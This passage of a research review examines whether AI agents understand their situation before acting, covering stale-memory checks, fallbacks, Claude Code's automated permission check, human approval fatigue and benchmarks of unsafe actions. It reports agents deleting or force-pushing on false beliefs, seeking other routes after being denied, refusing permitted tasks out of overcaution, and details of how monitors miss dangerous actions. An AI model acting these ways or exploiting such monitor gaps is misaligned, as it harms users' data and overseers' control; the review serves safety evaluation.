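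Even a perfect detector would only establish whether an input differs from the training data. Bensalem and colleagues note that this doesn't determine whether the agent is inside its operating domain. For example, the training data may include thousands of production servers that the agent must not touch.

Combining signals can reduce false alarms. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a system that raises an alarm only if a robot's observations are unusual and its choice of action is also uncertain. The system predicted 91% of failures while ignoring many unusual situations that the robot handled well. If a failure could injure someone, the paper suggests raising the alarm on either signal alone. Both signals depend on the robot's own model, so an agent that is confidently wrong about a familiar screen would trigger neither.

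### Comparing predictions with results

An agent can also test its beliefs about the environment by predicting the result of an action and comparing it with what happens. If the agent in the database job believes it is connected to staging, it might expect about 40 customer records. If a read-only count returns 212,000, the agent finds the mismatch before it has deleted anything.

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for playing games with unknown rules. The agent writes its theory of the game as a program and checks that the program reproduces everything that has happened so far. It then uses the program to plan a series of moves. Before each move, the program predicts the result, and at the first wrong prediction the system cancels the remaining moves and returns control to the agent.

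On 25 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this system and 58.7% with its ordinary coding tools, on a measure that compares its number of moves with that of first-time human players. To find out which parts helped, the researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games, removing one part at a time. Removing the check on predictions lowered the score most, from 72.9% to 52.4%. In one game, the agent wrongly assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations. It made 42 more moves after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Without the check, 58% of all moves in the ten games came after a prediction had failed in the same plan.

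In these games, the same move in the same state always has the same result, so any surprise means the theory is wrong. In a company's systems, a surprise may just mean that a colleague saved a file. The web agent in *WebATLAS* (2025) allows for such changes by making a new plan only when what it observes differs from what it expected by more than a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the agent makes a new plan every time an advertisement on a page changes, and if it is too high, the agent may overlook a small difference that matters, such as one word in a server's name.

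An agent can compare a predicted result with the actual one only after acting, which is too late if the action is irreversible. It therefore has to test its predictions on harmless steps, such as counting records or listing what a command would delete. A correct prediction is weak evidence that the agent is in the expected environment if the wrong environment would give the same result. For example, if staging is a full copy of production, finding the expected 212,000 customers doesn't show which of the two the agent is in.

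### StateWise and the outdated branch record

An agent that works on a project for months usually keeps notes on things like which server is for testing and which rules apply. A note that was correct when written can later become false. *PACMI* (2026) points out that an outdated memory may still be highly relevant to a task, so a search of the agent's memory will keep returning it. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 likely cases in which an agent kept acting on old information despite evidence against it.

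One example concerns a *branch*, a separate line of versions of a project's code. Teams can protect a branch so that changes must go through a *pull request*, which lets others review them first. A *force push* skips this review and replaces the shared history, possibly erasing colleagues' work. Suppose an agent noted in spring that a branch was unprotected, and the team protected it in summer. In autumn, the agent relies on its note and proposes a force push. The hosting service may reject the push, but an account with administrator rights can sometimes override the protection.

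StateWise intervenes between the proposal and the push. It first collects the records that could bear on the action, such as the branch's status, its name and the team's preferred style for messages. It then changes or removes one record at a time and has the agent plan again. If $P$ is the planner, $T$ the task, $S$ the retrieved records and $I_r(S)$ the same records with only $r$ changed or removed, then $r$ is *decision-critical* when

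$$P(T, I_r(S)) \neq P(T, S).$$

When the branch is marked as protected, the agent proposes a pull request instead of force-pushing, so the record of the branch's protection is critical. The agent still force-pushes when the message style changes, so StateWise can ignore the message style.

StateWise next checks whether the critical record is still true. It sends the hosting service a read-only query about the branch's status, which shows that the branch is protected. If the record had concerned a developer's wishes, StateWise would have sent the developer a specific question instead. StateWise then corrects the record for that branch only and keeps the old value as history. The agent plans again from the corrected record and proposes a pull request, which StateWise checks against the project's safety rules and permissions before allowing it. If the hosting service had not replied, the record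 would have remained unresolved and StateWise would have stopped the action.

Peng and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding cases. The right decision was to act in 125 cases and to stop in the other 25.

| Important record | Correct and safe outcomes | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

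A single wrong record caused unsafe actions in over 40% of cases. Deleting it prevented most of these, but left the agent without information it needed. StateWise did better starting from a wrong record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one, so correcting the error cannot explain all of its gain. Checking other records may also have helped. StateWise still failed in ten cases, nine in which it should have acted and one in which it should have stopped. It took no unsafe action in 150 cases, but its true rate of unsafe actions could still be about 2%.

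Simpler measures helped less. Requests for approval prevented unsafe actions, but the agent completed only 23% of the tasks that required an operation, or 30% when the request included reasons. On a separate set of 150 cases, an agent instructed to inspect the workspace and refresh old information reached the correct outcome in 42.0% of cases, compared with 88.7% for StateWise, and acted unsafely in 15.3%. The agent followed the instruction in only 105 cases, and didn't always check the fact that mattered.

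Most of the benefit came from verifying and correcting the record. Without either of these steps, the agent completed none of the required operations, while removing the final check on the action lowered the success rate by only 2.7 percentage points. The corrections also lasted across 32 sequences of four tasks, with the conversation and workspace reset each time. The agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% when the wrong record stayed in place. StateWise also worked with three other models, though that comparison used only 20 cases.

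StateWise requires extra work before each consequential action. If ten records could be relevant to a proposal, testing each one takes at least ten more planner calls. Peng and colleagues define measures for the added model calls, text and questions to users, but report no figures for them. A company therefore cannot tell from these results whether StateWise is affordable for routine work.

The tests were also simpler than ordinary projects. Each case had one faulty record, a program played the developer, and the designers had specified in advance which records could affect which actions and how to verify them. Two wrong records that support each other might go undetected by a test that changes one at a time. StateWise starts from stored records, so it may miss an assumption the agent never wrote down, like the PocketOS agent's apparent guess about staging.

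### Choosing a fallback

The right response to an unresolved doubt depends on whether the agent can undo the action and whether it can safely stop where it is.

| Task | Problem | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Rename files in a folder with snapshots | More files than expected | Rename a few, inspect the result, then continue or restore |
| Delete a volume permanently | The agent cannot confirm the environment | Leave the volume alone and ask |
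| Drive on a motorway | A sensor fails | Slow down and leave the traffic before stopping |
| Move a customer database, already half copied | The new server has an unexpected version | Finish or reverse the current batch, keep the old database in use, then ask |

When work is reversible, trying a small part of it is often the easiest way to get information. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) uses a similar progression for robot arms. The robot first pauses, in case a person is briefly in the way. If the problem persists, it shifts its position slightly, then returns to a state from which it has succeeded before. An agent should not experiment like this with permanent deletion, since even a small part of a production database may be irreplaceable.

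Stopping can cause harm. A car that halts in a fast lane creates a new danger, and Waymo's stopped taxis blocked an ambulance. An agent can also cause harm by stopping partway through a database migration. If a shop already sends new orders to the new server while old orders remain on the old one, staff are left with two incomplete databases. Designers should decide beforehand where the agent can stop safely, for example after each complete batch while the old database still holds everything. Thorough checks should come before the first step that the agent cannot reverse.

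The agent may also not know whether an interrupted step took effect. Repeating a batch of orders that did go through could create every order twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a read-only check after each action to classify the intended effect as present, absent or unknown. Some systems take a while to show a change, so when the result is unknown, the agent should wait and check again before repeating anything.

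*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) observes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. Claude Code allows this within limits. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automated check blocks dangerous actions and tells the agent to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if nobody is present. This is a good limit on a persistent agent, but it could stop a migration in the middle of a batch, so another program should be ready to finish or reverse the batch.

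### False alarms and careless approval

Harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so even a check that rarely flags harmless actions can produce mostly false alarms. The first stage of Anthropic's automated check, a quick filter, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage, a slower review of the flagged actions, reduced false alarms to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of dangerous ones. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would stop about 9 of them and 850 harmless actions, while both stages together would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Using both stages is probably better if people have to deal with the alarms, but the 17% comes from only 52 real dangerous actions.

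Careless approval appears to be common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

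Anthropic sells the product that this comparison favours, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People may be more careful with their own files, but this is hard to square with the decline during a session, because the stakes were the same throughout. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend among people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code: as they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and they asked for changes half as often. Some of that could be justified trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code both auto-approve actions and interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some replace individual approvals with general supervision.

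An automated check doesn't get tired, but it may lack the same information the agent lacks. Anthropic's check originally received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands, so that the agent could not persuade it to make a bad decision. With only those inputs, the check cannot distinguish a command sent to production through a mislabelled connection from one sent to staging. Anthropic has since given the check some facts about the environment, such as whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a project contains unsaved work that a command would discard.

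When a person has to approve an action, the request should describe the consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Earlier in the job, the agent copied raw invoice rows into a report, and now it asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine. In a study with 80 volunteers, people approved 55% of unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary request. They approved 32.5% when they saw the user's original restriction and a complete log of the agent's steps, and 24.2% when the request organised the same facts around a statement of what the action would do.

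The benefit over the log is uncertain, because the study was small and the difference could be due to chance. The better requests also took a median of 33 seconds to answer, compared with 16 for the ordinary ones, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate actions. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than people meet at work, so real users would probably be less alert.

At 33 seconds each, 100 requests a day would take 55 minutes, and five would take less than three. Designers can get closer to five by letting software decide whatever it can check and by having the agent ask about a whole plan instead of each command. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual requests. In the database job, the agent could use the one remaining request to tell the user that the command will permanently delete 212,000 customers, and that one of them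 placed an order four seconds ago.

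## Testing whether an agent's picture of its situation is accurate

A warning that a command will delete 212,000 customer records helps the user only if the agent has identified the right database and counted correctly. Researchers have spent decades testing whether pilots and air traffic controllers understand their situation accurately, and evaluators can adapt some of the same methods to AI agents.

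### Endsley's assessment technique

The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While a person works in a simulator, the researcher freezes the simulation without warning, so the person can't prepare, and blanks the displays, so they can't look anything up. The person then answers questions about the situation that cover all three of Endsley's levels. An air traffic controller might have to say how high a certain aircraft is, whether it is following its instructions, and which aircraft it will pass closest to. The researcher compares the answers with the true state of the simulation and then resumes it.

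*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which draws together 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies, reports that people's ratings of how well they understood a situation mostly fail to correlate with their SAGAT scores. These self-ratings are easier to collect, but they seem to reflect confidence and workload instead. Performance is also an imperfect substitute, because people can do well by luck. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), an analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

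The strongest evidence for SAGAT comes from a 2021 analysis by Endsley. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected a difference in awareness 85.5% of the time when theory predicted one, and 94% of the time in the 64 studies that used it as intended. The main alternative, in which people answer questions while they keep working with the displays on, detected the predicted differences only 64% of the time. People can also postpone those questions until they are less busy, so the method can miss the moments when their awareness is worst.

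Researchers disagree about whether pausing a task to test a person's awareness affects the results. Some reviews warn that pauses can harm performance and change the person's awareness. Endsley found no harm to performance or workload in any of the 11 studies that looked for it, whereas questions asked during the work caused harm in 6 of 15. A study of construction work found that pauses were more intrusive than questions during the work. Endsley invented SAGAT, the method that uses these pauses, so it would be good for someone else to repeat her analysis. Pauses can also change awareness without changing performance, because a question about a forgotten aircraft can remind the controller that it exists.

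### How the AISA project assessed an artificial system

AISA, a European research project that ended in 2022, built software to monitor air traffic alongside a human controller. The software stores its facts in a *knowledge graph*, a database of things and the relations between them. For example, the graph links an aircraft to its present altitude, the altitude the controller has cleared it for, and the point where it will leave the controller's sector. The software saves a new graph for each moment, so it also has a history.

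A second component applies rules based on expert knowledge. To decide whether an aircraft is climbing as instructed, it checks that the aircraft is not yet at its cleared altitude, is higher than it was, and is still gaining height. Predicting conflicts is harder, and for this the system uses a machine-learning module trained on past traffic. According to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, a conflict means that two aircraft are on course to come too close, usually within five nautical miles.

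The project automated 46 of the 57 monitoring tasks it had identified. *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) then compared the system with 20 licensed controllers in simulated traffic. People playing the pilots sometimes deliberately disobeyed instructions, for example by flying at the wrong speed. The researchers picked 20 of the 80 main exercises at random and counted how often the controllers and the system met the criteria for preserved awareness.

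| Check | Cases | Controllers | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft not following instructions | 458 | 96.1% | 100% |
| Aircraft due for handover to the next sector | 307 | 98.7% | 100% |
| Flight that has just made contact | 533 | 99.2% | 100% |
| Route through restricted airspace | 120 | 99.2% | 100% |
| Two aircraft in conflict | 78 | 79.5% | 87.2% |

The system and the controllers were scored by different criteria, so the system's higher scores do not show that it understood the traffic better. The system only had to produce the right message, whereas controllers had to act. The researchers counted controllers' awareness as degraded if they did not correct a disobedient aircraft within 30 seconds or if a conflict triggered the simulator's two-minute alarm, even if they had seen the problem and were dealing with something more urgent. The conflict score also covered only real conflicts,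 so a system that raised an alarm about every pair of aircraft would have scored 100%.

The controllers also used an unfamiliar simulator without some of their usual safety tools, and each did a job that two people normally share. The overall difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), in a test that treated five scores from the same controller as separate observations.

All ten of the system's errors were in predicting conflicts, the check that depends most on projection. It made no errors on the other four checks, which mostly compare recorded values with rules. CORDIS also reports that the conflict module needed further research. An average over all five checks would have hidden this weakness, because conflicts made up only 78 of the 1,496 cases.

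Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues, in *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System*, assessed the same system differently, using a published scale of machine awareness. The scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5 and depends on a system's functions, such as whether it keeps a history or can simulate the effects of an action. They placed AISA at Level 5, but only conditionally, because its checks catch some faulty inputs and miss others. The rating is generous because they let the best component represent the whole system on each requirement, and the system did not yet run in real time. They also accepted the altitudes agreed with neighbouring control centres as evidence that the system can distinguish itself from its peers, which Level 5 requires. Such a scale can help designers find missing functions, but a system rated at Level 5 can still be wrong about a particular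 aircraft.

### A probe test for software agents

SAGAT is easier to apply to a software agent than to a person in one respect. Evaluators can copy the agent's record at the moment of the pause and question only the copy, so the original run can continue without being disturbed by the questions.

In the database job, the evaluators could write the questions before the run and decide where the true answers will come from. When the agent proposes a command that changes something, the surrounding software would hold the command and make a fresh copy of the agent for each question, because a question about recent orders might give away the answer to one about customers. The copies would have no tools, for the same reason that SAGAT blanks the displays.

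| Level | Question | Source of the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which server does this connection lead to, and when did the latest order arrive? | The hosting company's records and the order log |
| Comprehension | Who depends on this database at present? | A log of the programs and people using it |
| Projection | If the command runs, how many rows will each table lose, and what else will change? | A trial of the command on a disposable copy of the whole system |

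The agent also gives a probability with each answer, such as a 5% chance that the database is production, and may say that it does not know. Recording "don't know" separately matters because an agent that says it does not know can then check.

Evaluators must get the true answers from sources other than the agent's own. If they relied on the same mislabelled settings file as the agent, they would mark its wrong answer as correct. They should also allow for answers they did not expect. If the only choices are "staging" and "production", the agent cannot give the right answer about a storage volume that serves both.

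Evaluators should also pause at random earlier points to find out when a false belief began. Anthropic's repeated questions to Mythos 5 about the PyPI incident served a similar purpose.

### What an answer can and cannot reveal

A controller whose displays are blanked can answer only from memory, but a copy of an agent still has the agent's entire record. The copy can search that record with the question in mind, which the original may not have done when it wrote the command. In the earlier example, the original relied on a settings file's "staging" label, although the file contained the production server's address. The copy may find that address when asked and answer correctly. This would show that the model can find the information when prompted, but not that the information influenced the command.

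The opposite can happen too. An agent may copy the right address into its command and still describe the server wrongly when asked.

Asking about the server may also prompt the agent to check it. To measure this effect, evaluators can restore the tools of several copies of the agent and let them continue in a simulated environment. Some copies are asked nothing, some are asked a neutral question, such as how many files they have opened, and some are asked about the server. Suppose that 20% of the first group inspect the server before deleting anything, compared with 22% of the second and 60% of the third. The question about the server would then account for most of the checking in the third group, and it would be a mistake to expect the same caution from an agent at work that isn't asked. Designers could use this effect by asking the question before every deletion, but they would then be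 testing a different system.

The wording of the questions matters for the same reason. "Which environment is this?" is more neutral than "Could this be production?", which hints at a danger. A model that suspects it is being tested may also answer more carefully than usual, so some of the questions should be about harmless facts.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose that evaluators pause an agent 200 times, 190 times in staging and 10 times in production. An agent that always answers "staging" is right in 95% of cases and wrong in every dangerous one. Evaluators can expose this by calculating *recall* separately for each state $s$:

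$$\text{recall}(s) = \frac{\text{pauses in } s \text{ that the agent identified correctly}}{\text{all pauses in } s}.$$

The agent's recall is 190/190 for staging and 0/10 for production.

Its stated probabilities need a separate measure. An agent is *well calibrated* if, among all the cases where it gives a 5% chance of production, about 5% are production. To measure this, evaluators sort the $N$ pauses into groups with similar stated probabilities. If group $b$ has $n_b$ pauses, an average stated probability of $\bar p_b$ and an actual share of production cases $f_b$, then

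$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_b - f_b \rvert.$$

Here are three invented agents facing the same 200 pauses. An answer counts as "production" if the stated chance is above 50%.

| Stated chance of production | Accuracy | Recall, staging | Recall, production | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 95% | 190/190 | 0/10 | 5 points |
| Always 5% | 95% | 190/190 | 0/10 | 0 |
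| 60% in 15 pauses (9 of them production), 1% in the other 185 | 96.5% | 184/190 | 9/10 | 0.4 points |

The second agent is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the two environments apart. The third distinguishes them much better, though its accuracy is only 1.5 points higher.

The second agent may still be far safer than the first. Given the losses in the earlier storage-volume example, an agent that acted on its stated 5% would check before every deletion, while one that acted on 0% would never check. When an action is irreversible and checking is easy, assigning enough probability to being wrong matters more than having the right best guess.

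Ten production cases are too few for a firm conclusion. With 9 out of 10 correct, the third agent's true recall could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Evaluators can include more production cases, using realistic copies so that nobody's data is at risk. If half the pauses are in production, recall is still meaningful, but overall accuracy would no longer describe ordinary work. An agent whose probabilities reflect the usual rarity of production might also look badly calibrated. Evaluators can't verify very small probabilities even with a large test, since checking a stated chance of one in 200,000 would take several hundred thousand pauses.

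### What agents notice when something has already gone wrong

In two studies from October 2026, researchers put agents in a situation where something had already gone wrong and observed what they did, instead of asking them about their situation. This avoids leading questions, but it can miss an agent that notices a problem without mentioning it or acting on it.

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen can return it to an earlier state. They started from successful runs and kept only those that succeeded again in three replays. They then went back to a step in the middle, had the agent take a wrong action there, and let it continue. A recovery counted only if the screen matched the earlier one almost exactly and the remaining steps of the original run led to success again. The second condition catches changes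 that a screenshot does not show, such as an altered settings file.

Agents rarely restored the earlier state on their own. On a benchmark of Linux tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of cases when it could take at most two steps and in 6% when it could take ten. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 18% to 5%. The rates are low partly because of how the test works, since an agent may repair a mistake by moving forward to a different but good state. When the researchers told the agents to go back and showed them the screen to return to, recovery rose by an average of 17.86 percentage points across Linux and Windows tasks. The agents therefore had some ability to recover that they did not use without being told.

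Incomplete recovery led to new errors. In one case, an agent was changing a document's font, and after the attempted recovery a command-line window covered the font menu. The agent scrolled as though the menu were still open. Its picture of the screen was out of date, even though it had just received a new screenshot. Another agent clicked an alignment button without first selecting the text, because the cursor was already over the button. Bang and colleagues give these as examples and don't report how common each error was.

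Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, used mistakes agents had made while working. Six agents carried out long tasks on a simulated personal computer with up to 17 applications, including email, banking and shopping. The researchers had worked out the correct value at every step, so they could trace each of 619 failed runs to the decision that caused the failure. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes and replayed each run to a point between 0 and 25 steps after that decision, which produced 2,250 faulty situations. An agent then took over with the task and the history, including up to 20 recent screenshots, but no warning that anything was wrong.

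Nearly a quarter of the failures began when an agent misjudged its current situation. In 9.7% it was wrong about how much of the task it had done, in 8.0% it misread the state of a page or program, and in 5.8% it misread or missed a visible detail. One agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, and ordered nine trophies. Another tried to type a command, but it never reached the command line. The screen showed an empty prompt, but the agent believed the command was still running and waited 96 times in a row until it ran out of steps.

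The agents did not notice most errors. An AI judge checked the first three passages of reasoning after each takeover for any sign that the agent had recognised a problem in the earlier work. The highest rate was 44.0%, for Claude Opus 4.8 taking over five steps after the mistake, and the other five agents stayed below 33% at every point. The true rates could be higher, because an agent that realised the mistake later, or did not write it down, would count as unaware. The figures for the strongest agents are also uncertain, since only 139 of the 2,250 situations came from Opus 4.8 and 69 from GPT 5.5.

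Skill at a task did not guarantee that an agent would notice its mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of a set of related tasks from a clean start, given three attempts at each, but recognised only 8–19% of the errors in its own failed runs. This is partly because evidence of an error tends to come late. The median error became apparent 17 steps after the decision that caused it, and 60% of the errors that became apparent did so only at the last step. Evaluators could find such errors sooner by questioning the agent before a consequential action, provided they know the true state at that point.

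Hu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 runs that began with an undetected mistake and ended with its repair. This raised the model's recognition of its own earlier errors from 19.9% to 35.2%, compared with 23.6% after training on successful runs of the same tasks. But the share of tasks it could finish after such errors, given three attempts, rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%. Across the six original agents, the average success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent recognised the error and 12.2% in runs where it didn't. Many agents identified a problem but left the faulty data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences.

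## Testing whether accurate awareness leads to safe action

An agent can recognise a danger when asked about it and still cause the harm while working. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap with three tests on the same scenarios.

### Knowing about a risk and avoiding it

Tang and colleagues ran several agents in ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the agent's tools, and kept 328 runs in which the agent had done something risky. In the *knowledge test*, a model reads a short description of such a run, such as an agent deleting files to free up disk space without checking whether they mattered, and judges whether this is risky. In the *identification test*, the model makes the same judgment after reading the full record of the run, with every command and result. In the *execution test*, the model takes over just before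 the risky action and chooses what to do next. Another model grades the safety of its actions from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4 | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% |
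| Average of all nine models | 99.3% | 78.2% | 13.3% |

The drop between the first two tests probably reflects a difference in comprehension. The short description isolates the relevant fact, whereas the model has to find it in the full record. The drop is much larger in the execution test, where nobody mentions risk. When Tang and colleagues added safety guidelines to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 18.3% to 55.2% and DeepSeek-R1's from 15.6% to 69.2%. The models had knowledge they did not use until prompted. Having a second copy of the same model review each proposed action raised the rates further, to 79.6% and 78.1%.

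The test design exaggerates the gap in two ways. Every scenario was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100% on knowledge and identification. The execution test also used only situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so the 13.3% figure does not estimate how often these models act safely in ordinary work.

### Results on newer models

The closest follow-up on 2026 models, though not an exact repeat, is *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026). It stopped recorded runs at a dangerous point and had 20 models write their next thought and action. Three AI judges graded each thought on a scale based on Endsley's levels, from not recognizing the risk to predicting its consequences. They graded the safety of the action separately.

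The scenarios came in two versions, depending on whether the agent could do what the user asked without causing harm. Suppose a user wants to save electricity by switching off some devices at home. The agent can do this safely by leaving the refrigerator and the security camera on. If the user asks to switch off everything, the agent has to question or change the request. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when they could fulfill the request safely and in 27–40% when they could not. For other general-purpose open-weight models, the ranges were 12–22% and 58–83%.

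Models that stated the risk usually acted more safely, but Llama 3.1 (8B) still acted unsafely in about half of the cases where it had done so. Across the models, unsafe actions most often came after the model missed the risk and carried out the request. Failing to notice the risk therefore seems to matter more than the earlier study's figures suggest. The labels for actions and thoughts are uncertain, since the judges agreed with people on 79% of the checked actions and 68% of the checked thoughts.

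Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of a scenario at a time. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 45 of 86 previously safe responses became unsafe. Some responses would have changed by chance, but increasing the number of people or things affected changed only 14 of 78. In one case, after the user had approved sharing customers' personal data outside the company and gone offline, models stopped asking before they sent it. Whether that is unsafe depends on whether the user had the right to approve the sharing, so a test's designers need to settle that question before they score the answer.

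### Changing one fact at a time

A paired test keeps the task fixed and changes one safety-relevant fact, so that the right action changes too. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) calls the harmless version of a risky scenario its *safe twin*. The paper's rules require both versions to have the same tools where possible and comparable complexity, because an agent might otherwise respond to some other difference. For the database job, testers could write three pairs.

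| Where the fact is | Safe version | Unsafe version | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | The connection message names the staging server | It names the production server | Delete the test records in staging; leave production alone |
| Must be sought | A query would identify the server as staging | The same query would identify it as production | Run the query, then delete or stop |
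| Contradicts the instructions | The user says "this is staging", and it is | The user says the same, but the server is production | Delete in staging; in production, stop and report the contradiction |

Scoring both versions together exposes agents that ignore the fact. If $a$ is the proposed deletion, the agent's sensitivity to the fact is

$$\Delta = P(a \mid \text{safe}) - P(a \mid \text{unsafe}).$$

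An agent that always deletes scores 0, and so does one that always refuses. A perfect agent scores 1.

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this measure to 300 pairs in which the fact was visible. In one pair, a policy either permitted or prohibited an upload. *SameFact* measured each model's sensitivity both when the model judged whether to allow an action and when it chose its own next action.

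| Model | Sensitivity when judging | Sensitivity when acting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 points | 42.0 points |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 10.8 |

As a judge, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions and almost none of the safe ones. As an agent, it took the proposed action in every safe case and in 98.3% of the unsafe ones, so the visible fact hardly affected what it did. Presenting the next action as a decision at a checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8 to 29 points. None of the six was a leading closed model, so the gap between judging and acting may be smaller in stronger agents.

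Stronger agents have more trouble when they must look for the fact they need. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 656 cases. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge. It passes only if it first establishes that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund. Reading the amount of a different charge does not count, even if the two amounts are equal. A program checks the order of events, so an agent that refunds the right charge by luck fails.

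Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, judged 97.7% of proposed actions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the tasks that required one action and 63.4% of those that required it to investigate and then take no action. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, scored 96.5%, 52.7% and 65.7% on the same three measures. The cases differed between stages, so the gaps between these scores don't show how much having to act matters. Agents often stopped investigating too early or acted before they had the evidence, but once they had it, they usually carried out a single action correctly. The agents in Lin and colleagues' tests therefore failed mainly because they lacked information, whereas the smaller models in the upload test overlooked information they already had.

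Instructions that contradict the environment are harder to score. In one kind of robot test, *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) changes only the instruction, adding a false assumption about the scene. A robot might hear "take the cup to the left of the plate" when the only cup is on the right. The speaker may have confused left and right, or may mean a cup that is not there. Picking up the wrong cup does little harm, but an agent should ask before an irreversible deletion. An agent could pass these tests by always distrusting the user, so testers should also include cases where the instruction is right and the environment is misleading, such as a retired server that still has "production" in its name.

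### Agents that are safe because they refuse

An agent that is cautious about everything can score well on tests that contain only dangerous tasks. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 systems on four versions of each of 1,000 tasks, including one that looked risky but was permitted and one that looked routine but was forbidden.

| System | Safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks | Completed risky-looking permitted tasks |
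|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 66.4% | 90.2% |

These results are evidence against the idea that current agents usually carry out dangerous actions regardless of what they know. They also suggest that the best safety scores depend partly on how a task looks. In 16 of the 17 systems, the most common failure within a matched pair was to handle the forbidden task safely and fail the permitted one. Kimi K3 was as safe as GPT-5.5 and completed twice as many permitted tasks, so the trade-off between safety and completing permitted tasks is not fixed. However, the forbidden tasks were disguised harmful requests, and an agent that is good at spotting bad intentions may be no better than others at noticing that an honest user has connected it to the wrong server.

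### Harm from ordinary requests

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (February 2026), Jones, Zhang and colleagues looked for harm in tasks with no attacker and no harmful request. They started with 66 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate an Ubuntu Linux computer. For each task, a language model suggested a plausible harm and reworded the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely. Other models rejected rewordings that were unrealistic or asked for the harm. An agent then tried the task, and if it did no harm, a model used the record of the run to reword the instruction again, for up to ten rounds.

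| Agent | Harm found, system tasks | Harm found, tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% of 109 starting instructions | 60.8% of 194 |
| Operator | 81.6% of 136 | 67.8% of 171 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% of 60 | 86.7% of 60 |

For Haiku and Operator, the table includes only tasks in which the original instruction caused no harm in five runs. The Opus tasks were not filtered this way. Researchers reviewed a sample of the reported harms and confirmed 79.5% of them, so the true figures are probably lower. They also checked 50 "harmless" labels and agreed with 98% of them.

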